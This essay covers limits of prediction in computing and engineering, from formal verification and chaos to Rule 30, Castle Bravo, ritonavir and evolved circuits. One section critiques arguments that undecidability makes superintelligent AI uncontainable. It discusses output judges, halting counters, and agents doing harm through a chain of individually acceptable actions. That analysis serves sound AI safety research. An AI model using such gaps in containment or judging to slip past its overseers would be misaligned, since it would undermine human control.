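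A builder has a better option, because Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out methods that work for every program, and a builder has to understand only one. For example, to find the largest number that divides both 48 and 18, a program can divide 48 by 18 and keep the remainder, 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves 0. The last divisor, 6, is the answer. This program halts for every pair of positive whole numbers, because the remainder gets smaller each time and cannot fall below 0. Nobody has found a similar quantity that settles whether Antihydra halts. Programmers usually have such a reason in mind when they write a loop, whereas the hard busy beaver machines were found by searching every possible table.

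### Proofs about a kernel and a compiler

*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets an exact specification, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. One of the best-known examples is the kernel seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with the computer. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's code does only what its specification allows. It follows that the kernel finishes every request and never crashes, whatever other programs send it.

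The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. While working on it, the team found well over a hundred faults in code they had already tested. So they knew what seL4 would do only once they had completed the proof, even though they had built the kernel themselves.

They also had to assume that the hardware, the start-up code, about 600 lines written directly in the processor's instructions, and the compiler, which translates C into those instructions, all worked correctly. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor by checking the translated code. But in 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read a kernel's private memory by measuring tiny differences in timing. The mathematics was still correct, but one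 of its assumptions about the hardware was false, so versions of seL4 for those processors needed a workaround.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified CompCert, a C compiler. They proved that if it compiles a program, the compiled code behaves as specified by the source code, provided the source code has a defined meaning in C. In 2009 the compiler and its proof came to about 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years.

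Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah later tested several C compilers, including CompCert, on millions of random programs and found errors in every compiler. In one case, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong in certain expressions because it treated −1 as a huge positive number. CompCert's wrong translations came from an early stage that the proof did not cover. By 2011 Leroy had extended the proof, and Yang's team found no wrong translations in the new version in about six years of processor time. The other compilers had faults in the stages that correspond to CompCert's verified core.

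Neither proof shows that a specification is what people want. If a programmer writes a plus sign where a minus sign should be, CompCert will faithfully translate the mistake.

### Does undecidability make advanced AI unpredictable?

Some researchers have used these theorems to argue that nobody could predict or control a very advanced AI. In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues consider a checker that can tell whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T and then harms people. The new program does harm only if T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

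A developer might reply that she needs to check only her own AI. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this by assuming that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, could run any program it was given. Predicting what this one AI would do with every possible input would then include predicting what every program would do. This is a good answer, but developers can restrict what a program does without predicting everything it will do. A web browser, for example, also runs whatever programs websites send it, and its developers block all web pages from reading the user's files without predicting which ones would try.

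The argument's definition of containment is also very demanding. A control strategy must block the AI whenever it would do harm *and* let it run whenever it would not. A controller that blocked everything it could not prove safe would fail this definition, even though no one would get hurt. A controller could also let the AI run and stop it just before a harmful step, which would work even for the program in the proof. It would have to recognise harmful steps in time, which may be very hard, but that difficulty is Wiener's problem of noticing mistakes too late and does not follow from the halting problem.

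Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as input and use a language that can express any program. But engineers verified the seL4 kernel even though it is written in a general-purpose language and must handle requests from arbitrary programs. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can specify "does not harm people" exactly enough to prove that a program satisfies it.

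Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites Rice's theorem but relies on a different proof. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof doesn't account for time or tools. Someone with a copy of the program and a million years might work out by hand what it decides in a second, but that would not make them as intelligent as the program in any useful sense. The argument is more plausible as a claim that people cannot predict every decision quickly and unaided.

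Even then, it does not justify Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes without predicting each step, as when developers of chess programs expect their programs to win without knowing the moves. One can also prove limits on a system without predicting its choices. The seL4 team proved that the kernel would never do certain things, whatever requests programs made.

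*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a modern spreadsheet program is expressive enough for the theorems to apply, if we ignore its limited memory. No method can predict what every possible spreadsheet will do, yet accountants rely on particular ones every day.

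Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, and propose that developers build only systems that are certain to halt. They imagine a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A simple neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle one could run the judge on the output for each. This soon becomes impractical, since even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 bits, which allows about 10¹²⁰ different pictures. It takes less computation to run the judge only when the AI produces an output, and replace anything unacceptable with a safe default. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

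Systems that act repeatedly are harder. A chatbot's network produces a small piece of text, adds it to the input and runs again until it produces a stop signal. It might never produce one, so developers limit the number of rounds. But if someone puts the chatbot inside another loop, so that it keeps choosing actions and seeing their results, the whole system may again run forever. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), suggests a counter that forces the whole system to stop. It also notes that the judge may be defined for only one output at a time. An agent could then do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable.

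This reply shows that undecidability does not prevent developers from building an AI they can prove things about. But "resolve" in the title of the 2025 paper overstates the result, because questions about any computer with finite memory were already decidable. A time limit helps only if it makes the checking short enough to do. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion steps a second each. A system whose alignment is decidable may also still be misaligned, as they make clear, and an AI that is certain to halt after an hour could do a great deal of damage before then.

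## What prediction costs when it is possible

People can have a method for answering a question and still lack the resources to use it. A human forecaster has to measure the present state, do the calculation, and sometimes deal with people or machines that respond to the forecast. Near the start of a book on probability in 1814, Laplace described an all-knowing intelligence without these limits, and added that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

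### Measuring the starting state

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to re-examine part of a weather simulation, so he typed in numbers from the middle of its printout and restarted the simulation from there. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so 0.506127 became 0.506. At first the new run matched the old one. Then the difference doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared.

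A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences between its states grow exponentially like this. If an error grows at a rate λ, then after a time *t* it is about e^(λ*t*) times its original size. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, which happens at

*t* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

The error doubled every four days, so λ is about 0.17 per day. Lorenz's initial error was 0.000127. If we call the forecast useless once the error reaches 1, the formula gives about 52 days, which fits what he saw.

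The useful life of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even much better measurements extend it only a little. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. In Lorenz's simulation that is 40 days, and adding another 40 would require reducing the error by another factor of a thousand.

How much this matters depends on λ. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but for them 1/λ is about five million years. The astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to only about 150 metres in ten million years, but reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in a hundred million years. Astronomers can therefore still predict next century's eclipses despite the chaos.

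The formula overestimates how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, because errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms. In 1969 Lorenz concluded that each improvement in measurement would gain less time than the one before. If the first gained four days and each later one gained half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed eight days. He put the real limit at a little over two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts of daily weather outside the tropics were useful for about ten days, and that starting conditions ten times more accurate would extend this by up to five days.

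The two-week limit is now in dispute. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The resulting forecasts were useful more than 30 days ahead, but nobody could have made them at the time, because the adjustments relied on the later weather. AI models may also underestimate how fast tiny errors grow, as Tobias Selz and George Craig found for a similar model in 2023.

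### Two rules, one shortcut

Even a perfectly measured system may take a long time to calculate. In an *elementary cellular automaton*, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour depends only on three cells in the row above: the one directly above and that cell's two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered. Two of them are:

- *Rule 90.* A cell is black if the cells to its upper left and upper right have different colours.
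- *Rule 30.* Take the cell directly above and the one to the upper right. If either is black, the new cell gets the opposite colour to the cell at its upper left. If both are white, it gets the same colour.

Here is what each rule produces from a single black cell (#):

```
Rule 90              Rule 30

.......#.......      .......#.......
......#.#......      ......###......
.....#...#.....      .....##..#.....
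....#.#.#.#....      ....##.####....
...#.......#...      ...##..#...#...
..#.#.....#.#..      ..##.####.###..
.#...#...#...#.      .##..#....#..#.
#.#.#.#.#.#.#.#      ##.####..######
```

The Rule 90 pattern is Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with odd numbers black and even numbers white. Counting the top row as row 0, the cell in row *n* that is *x* places right of the centre is black if the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*) is odd, where *k* = (*n* + *x*)/2. If *k* is not a whole number, the cell is white. There is a quick test for whether C(*n*, *k*) is odd. Write both numbers in binary, and check that *n* has a 1 wherever *k* has one. For the cell 40 places right of the centre in row 1,000, *k* is 520:

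```
n = 1000     1111101000
k =  520     1000001000
```

The cell is black. Two places further right, *k* is 521, which in binary ends in a 1 where 1,000 has a 0, so that cell is white. Running the rule to row 1,000 would take about a million cell updates.

Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the rule's centre column: whether it ever starts repeating itself, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps of work. Running the rule takes about *n*² updates. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an amateur project.

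Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the centre column never settles into a single colour, but it could still settle into a longer repeating pattern. Rule 150 has a shortcut for the column next to its centre, where a cell's colour depends only on whether *n*, in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros. A device with a few internal states can find the colour by reading the digits from right to left. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any such device for Rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out a very simple shortcut of this kind, though one of another kind could exist.

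People's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed they had to calculate all the earlier digits of π to get a distant one. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip the earlier digits in binary. His method still takes at least about *n* steps to find the *n*th digit, so a method that skips the earlier results can require a lot of computation.

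### What it means to have no shortcut

Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 is *computationally irreducible*, meaning roughly that nobody can learn its outcome much faster than by running it. Zwirn and Delahaye looked for an exact definition. Requiring every program that predicts the outcome to produce the same rows as the automaton would be too strict, because a program could work with all the colours reversed and produce none of those rows, yet save no effort.

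Zwirn and Delahaye call an automaton irreducible if every program that can find its *n*th row for any given *n* has to produce, in order, some data for each earlier row from which that row could be recovered with little extra work. By "little" they mean much less work than the most efficient simulation does in an average step. They prove that no program can then be more efficient than that simulation by more than a constant factor.

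They left open whether any specific process meets the definition, but suggested candidates, including Rule 30 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 do not qualify, because one can reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with nine squarings and five doublings, without calculating most of the powers in between. For large *n*, this is far quicker than listing them all.

Even if a process is irreducible, a faster computer can carry out the same steps sooner, so builders can often predict what a program will do by running a copy of it on a test machine. This works only if the copy receives the same inputs as the original and finishes before anyone needs the answer.

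Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, tested how often they could predict the results of very small programs without running them to the end. They gave every Turing machine with three states and two symbols the numbers 0 to 20 as inputs, and stopped each run after 1,000 steps. When a machine had not finished, they used software to look for a formula that fitted its results on other inputs and to predict the missing output, running time and memory use from it. They then checked the predictions by running the machines for longer.

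The improved software failed on only 8 of 1,684 cases, or 0.47%. In a sample of 30,955 four-state machines, it failed on 69 in the first round. Some of its mistakes looked reasonable, such as predicting 45,925 steps in one sequence of running times when the machine took 43,739.

So it is easy to predict the results of most tiny machines before they finish running, but this is weak evidence about larger programs, because most tiny machines do something dull. The eight failures were the machines that used the most time and memory, so a shortcut would have been most useful for them. One ran for 894,481,409 steps.

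### A guarantee that some calculations are slow

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which guarantees that some calculations will always take many steps, whatever anyone discovers later. Under the theorem, computers can answer strictly more yes-or-no questions if they have more time, provided the time grows by more than a modest factor. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*², where *n* is the length of the input.

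The proof gives the contrary program from the halting problem a time limit. Imagine a program that takes the text of another program, *n* characters long, and runs that program on that same text for up to *n*³ steps. If the other program answers yes, ours answers no, and otherwise ours answers yes. Suppose a faster program always gave the same answers as ours within about *n*² steps. If both were given the faster program's text, padded with comments if necessary to make it long enough, the faster program would finish within our time limit and ours would give the opposite answer. So no program can always give the same answers as ours in about *n*² steps.

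Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no general-purpose simulator can predict what every program will do much faster than the programs run. A builder may still find a shortcut for her own program, as people did for Rule 90.

The theorem doesn't tell us which practical problems are hard. Arguments that a particular problem is hard usually rest on an unproved assumption, which can turn out to be false. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle with many on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the worst puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's models proved it false in October 2026 (Moon 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*).

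A month later, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved without any such assumption that calculating the *permanent* is hard. The permanent is a certain sum of products of the numbers in a square table, and calculating it takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the table's size. But nobody has settled whether P equals NP, which is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The time hierarchy theorem holds whether or not P equals NP.

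### Weak emergence and epistemic opacity

The philosopher Mark Bedau defined *weak emergence* in 1997 as behaviour that follows from a system's parts but can be derived only by simulating the system. In the Game of Life, a glider's position after 400 steps is not weakly emergent, because people can calculate it directly. The R-pentomino, another pattern in the game, eventually settles down, and this behaviour is a better candidate because the known way to derive it is to run the pattern.

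Bedau later argued that weak emergence comes from the system rather than from human limitations, because even the intelligence Laplace imagined would have to work through the steps. This is plausible for the R-pentomino, but nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to predicting its behavior.

Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether its results are correct. He called it *essentially* opaque if beings like her could never know all the relevant steps. He was interested in computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a scientist to check one by one.

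A process can be opaque or weakly emergent without being both. A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages is opaque to an employee who has never seen it, but her pay isn't weakly emergent. Someone who works through fifty steps of the R-pentomino on squared paper has seen every step, so the process isn't opaque to her, even if there was no quicker way to get the result. A builder can make a program less opaque by reading its documentation or recording what it does, but this doesn't create a quicker way to get the result if none exists.

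### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose an engineer makes a box with a lamp and two buttons, marked ON and OFF. A forecaster has to press one of the buttons to announce whether the lamp will be on at noon. If she presses ON, the lamp stays off, and if she presses OFF, it comes on. She cannot announce a correct forecast, even though the wiring is deterministic and she has the complete diagram.

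In 1960 the physicist Donald MacKay argued that even if a scientist could predict someone's choice from the state of her brain, telling her the prediction would change that state, so the prediction might no longer hold. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person who wants to defy a predictor and has the same data and computing power. She does not need to be told the prediction, because she can work it out herself and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both have time to finish their calculations. Each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so the time each needs depends on how much the other has.

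None of this refutes determinism. The box's wiring and the forecaster's choice of button together fix what the lamp does, and the trick works only because the box responds reliably. A bystander who knows which button the forecaster will press can write the correct forecast on a piece of paper and keep it in his pocket.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers explained the paradox in 2010 by distinguishing predictors outside the universe from predictors inside it. Determinism implies that an outside observer could in principle predict everything in the universe, as Laplace imagined, but not that an inside predictor could, since other things in the universe may respond to the prediction. They argue that this limit does not come from ignorance, and the box example supports their argument because the forecaster has complete information about the box.

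A public forecast can still be correct if the outcome it leads to is the one it announced. Suppose that 900 − *F*/2 drivers use a bridge after hearing a radio forecast of *F* cars. A forecast of 900 cars brings only 450, and a forecast of 400 brings 700, but a forecast of 600 brings 600. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast. Their result doesn't help with the box, because the lamp has no intermediate states. To find the correct forecast for the bridge, the forecaster has to know how drivers react to the radio as well as how they drive.

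### The pressure of a gas

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and forecasting the path of even one is hopeless. Each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by a few hundred. Measuring the molecule a thousand times more accurately therefore gains little more than one collision, or roughly a ten-billionth of a second. Yet anyone with a thermometer can calculate the pressure of the air:

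*p* = *NkT*/*V*

Here *N* is the number of molecules, *T* the temperature above absolute zero, *V* the volume and *k* a constant of nature. If a sealed bottle of air warms from 20 °C to 50 °C, the pressure rises by about 10%.

This works because pressure is the combined effect of very many impacts, and their irregularities cancel out. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, or 10%. For *N* independent parts, the typical deviation as a fraction of the total is proportional to 1/√*N*. In a litre of air, this fraction is less than one part in a hundred billion.

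The parts can depend on one another somewhat, as long as their deviations do not all go the same way. A bank can predict total withdrawals quite well when thousands of savers each withdraw money for their own reasons, but it may run out of cash if they withdraw it because they see others doing so. The gas is also easier to predict because collisions soon make its pressure independent of how the molecules were first arranged, so the few quantities in the formula are enough.

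Abbott's *Emergence Explained* quotes Cosma Shalizi, who defines emergence by this kind of advantage. Large-scale variables emerge from small-scale ones if they are determined by the small-scale ones and are easier to predict. The pressure of a gas is emergent by this definition but not by Bedau's, because nobody has to simulate the molecules to derive it.

Averages can also be predictable in chaotic or apparently irreducible systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the amount of sunlight depends on the season and not on last month's storms. For shorter periods, weather services run dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting states and report how many produce rain.

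Something similar is true of Rule 30, where reversing the colour of the cell at another cell's upper left always reverses that other cell. So reversing the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always reverses the later cell too. If fair coin tosses choose the starting row, every later cell is therefore equally likely to be black or white. This does not settle Wolfram's question about the pattern that starts from a single black cell, although 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in that pattern's centre column are black.

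Some large-scale patterns can be predicted exactly. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, cited by Zenil and colleagues, replaced blocks of several cells with single cells and found that some apparently irreducible automata became predictable. The method does not seem to help much with Rule 30.

Builders may need only a limit on what a system can do. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, moves chaotically. But if it starts from rest and nothing pushes it, its centre of mass cannot rise above its starting height, because that would take more energy than it has. An engineer can use this limit without calculating the pendulum's motion.

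Averages are much less useful when something in the system amplifies single events. A physicist can predict very accurately how much of a large sample of radioactive material will decay in an hour. But suppose someone connects a Geiger counter to an alarm that rings at the first click, and puts it beside a source that causes one click an hour on average. The alarm has about a 63% chance of ringing within the hour, and no one can find out whether it will by measuring the average more precisely.

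## Machines, drugs and cells that surprised their builders

Someone who connects a Geiger counter to an alarm knows that she cannot predict when it will ring. Other builders had detailed calculations, a long run of successful tests or a complete parts list, and their products still surprised them. Some did not fully know the parts and their arrangement (premise 1 of the builder's inference) or perhaps the laws (premise 2), and others could not work out the result.

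### A bomb twice as powerful as expected

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the designers' prediction at 6 to 7 megatons, the energy of 6 to 7 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15 megatons.

The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings, and the rest was the more common lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as filler, but a fast neutron can split it into helium, tritium and another neutron, so it would have served as fuel too.

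The reaction is real, and physicists did underestimate it. They express how readily a nucleus reacts with neutrons as a *cross section*, measured in millibarns. A paper published on the day of the test estimated 50 millibarns for one version of the reaction. That July, Thomas (1954) calculated the total in *Determination of the 14-MeV Li7(n,n'a)T Cross Section*. He took 490 millibarns for all collisions that took substantial energy from the neutron and subtracted 55 and 110 for two kinds that leave the nucleus whole. The result was 325, give or take 75, and the modern value is 302.

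Even so, Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. When they and their colleagues at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to it. The Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real cause. The designers may have had poor figures for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, in which case premise (2) was false. But other parts of the calculation may have been too crude, and Bates and Chadwick think nobody may ever fully understand the error.

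The designers were also less surprised than people often say. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that on 18 February the designers sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit on the yield that allowed for about 15 megatons. The leaders planned to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, based the distances for aircraft on an even higher limit, which may have saved lives that day. These precautions did not help the roughly 665 islanders who received too much radiation from the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud almost as large.

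### The second crystal form of ritonavir

Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir, an HIV drug, in 1996. The body cannot absorb it as a solid, so the capsules contained it in solution. In a talk transcribed in the International Association of Physicians in AIDS Care's *Norvir Advisory* (1998), Steve Lichter, an Abbott manufacturing director, said that about 240 batches had passed the test of how well the capsules dissolve. Then, in late May and early June 1998, ten batches in a row failed, with no earlier trend toward failure.

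The molecules were the same as before, but some had packed together into a different crystal. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000) calls the old crystal Form I and the new one Form II. Form II has a more complete set of hydrogen bonds between its molecules, so it is harder to dissolve. At 5 °C, a millilitre of a 4:1 mixture of ethanol and water dissolves 236 milligrams of Form I but only 45 of Form II. Abbott had filled the capsules with a nearly saturated solution of Form I, which contained far more of the drug than could stay dissolved once crystals of Form II began to grow.

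Form II was also very hard to get rid of. A tiny crystal can act as a *seed*, a template on which more molecules settle in the same pattern. Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein estimate in *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (2015) that a barely visible speck could contain as many as ten billion seeds. Abbott fitted a production line with new tanks, pipes and air filters, but the first batch from it contained crystals. Scientists who had handled Form II visited the company's Italian factory, where nobody had detected it before, and it appeared there soon afterwards. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open whether this was a coincidence. Abbott had to move patients to an unpleasant-tasting liquid while it developed a new capsule.

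Abbott's chemists knew the molecule's exact structure, and they had searched for other crystal forms and found none. Premise (1) was still false, because a molecule's structure does not determine how copies of it will pack together in a crystal, just as a list of atoms does not distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether. The chemists also had no way to know whether a seed crystal was drifting around the factory. They never established what produced the first seed, although Lichter thought a change in manufacturing conditions was more likely than a single freak event.

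Chemists could now predict part of this. Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, had a computer generate possible ritonavir crystals and calculated the energy of each. Form II came out as the most stable, 1.62 kilojoules per mole below Form I. If the energy difference is Δ*G*, the ratio of the two solubilities is roughly

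e^(Δ*G*/*RT*) = e^(1,620 / (8.314 × 300)) ≈ 1.9,

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature, here 300 kelvin. So at room temperature Form II should be about half as soluble, which is close to what chemists measure. Iuzzolino and colleagues conclude that such a warning would have led Abbott to choose a more tolerant formula and avoid a loss of about $250 million.

They knew the answer before they began, but the search covered a large range of possible crystals and did not depend on knowing it. The method has a bigger limitation: it finds which crystals would be stable, but chemists still have little ability to predict whether or when one will form. The search also considered only crystals with one independent molecule in the repeating pattern. Form III, which chemists discovered much later, has four, so this search would have missed it, though luckily Form III is unstable.

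### A genome that its makers could write but not read

In 2016 a team led by the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with fewer genes than any other cell that can grow by itself in a nutrient broth. The team had made the cell's DNA chemically and knew all 531,560 of its base pairs, or letters (JCVI, *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell*). Yet *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Strychalski, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2016) reported that 149 of the cell's 473 genes had unknown functions.

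This was possible because the team had not invented the genes. It started from a synthetic version of a natural bacterium's genome, with 901 genes, and interrupted genes at random to find out which ones the cell could lose. It then built smaller genomes from the rest and put them into living cells of a related species. If a cell dies without a gene, researchers learn that the gene is necessary but not what it does. An earlier design that relied more on what biologists already knew had failed to produce a living cell.

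The number of unknown genes has fallen since, but people count them in two ways. The broader count, originally 149, included 84 genes whose general type biologists could guess. They might know, for example, that a gene's protein carries something across the cell's membrane, but not what it carries. The narrower count included only the other 65, whose general type they could not guess. In April 2021 John Glass of JCVI told BioWorld that the broader count was down to between 85 and 100. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest narrower count, 56 proteins with no useful description, and predicts functions for about a quarter of them. That leaves roughly 42 without a suggested function, and the new predictions still need laboratory tests.

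The cell's behaviour was unexpected too. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019), the cells grew into long filaments and bubbles, and their number took two to three hours to double, compared with one hour for the version with 901 genes. Pelletier, Sun and colleagues found in *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (2021) that normal division requires seven genes together. According to JCVI, nobody had known what five of them did.

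Removing genes also affected some of the genes that remained. At JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* (2026), Enguang Fu and colleagues reported that the cuts had deleted several promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. A closely related minimal cell therefore made less of a protein that helps organise its DNA, even though it still had that protein's gene.

Premise (1) was only partly true of syn3.0, because the team wrote the genome but took the rest of the first cell from nature. The derivation failed even for the part they wrote. Biologists can easily translate a gene into the chain of amino acids that makes up its protein, but they often can't tell what the protein will do among hundreds of others. Fu and colleagues, who are helping to simulate the whole cell, set how strongly it uses its genes from measurements of real cells rather than calculating this from the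 sequence.

### Five cells connected to nothing

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that nobody had designed. He used a chip made of small cells that can perform different logical operations and connect to their neighbours in different ways. He wanted a block of 100 cells to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output voltage high for one and low for the other.

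A string of 1,800 bits specified all the settings and connections. Thompson began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how well the output separated the tones. He bred new strings by combining the better ones and changing a few bits at random. After two or three weeks and several thousand generations, the chip separated the tones almost perfectly. Engineers normally time such signals with a clock, but Thompson had not provided one. The cells react within a few billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

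To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values. Doing this to most of the block had no effect, and only 32 working cells were left. Five of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant, and one of them was crucial. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The same string worked less well on another part of the same chip. The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C that the laboratory had gone through during the experiment, but got worse outside it.

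Thompson had a complete list of the cells' settings and wires. Such a list is enough for an ordinary digital circuit, whose cells affect one another only through the wires. Premise (1) was false for Thompson's circuit because the list left out other connections between the cells. These connections were still physical, so a full description of the chip's currents and fields would have included them.

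### Three thousand transistors and three video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a chip whose wiring was fully known. The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed it and reconstructed its wiring, which let them simulate all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them as if they were an animal's behaviours.

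Their first method was to remove one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all the games from starting. The most interesting transistors were those whose removal stopped only one game. Each transistor does a tiny part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games use different mixtures of operations. But a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of these transistors were for *Donkey Kong*.

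Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last dot on the screen. Some transistors' activity matched it closely, although their functions had no direct connection with brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical method for finding shared patterns did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the processor is organised to fetch an instruction, decode it, and send numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic.

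Some neuroscientists replied that a processor is a poor substitute for a brain. Brains are noisy and have no central clock, and many neurons often share a job, so losing one often does less harm than losing a transistor. Others objected to the use of games and said a sensible experimenter would run short programs, perhaps one that only adds 2 and 3, and see what changed when it added 2 and 4. Jonas and Kording had already raised several of these differences, but they argued that methods meant for brains should at least work on something much simpler.

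The objections weaken the paper's conclusions about neuroscience, but not what it shows about the builder's inference. People can have every physical fact about a machine and still lack a useful account of it. All three premises held, and anyone could predict the chip's next state by running the simulation. But Jonas and Kording's methods failed to recover the middle of Marr's three levels, the procedure that the hardware carries out. The 6502's designers knew that procedure because they had chosen it, and an engineer who knows what processors are usually like could probably reconstruct it from the wiring.

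### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however good their parts are. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to carry away the reactor's heat stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

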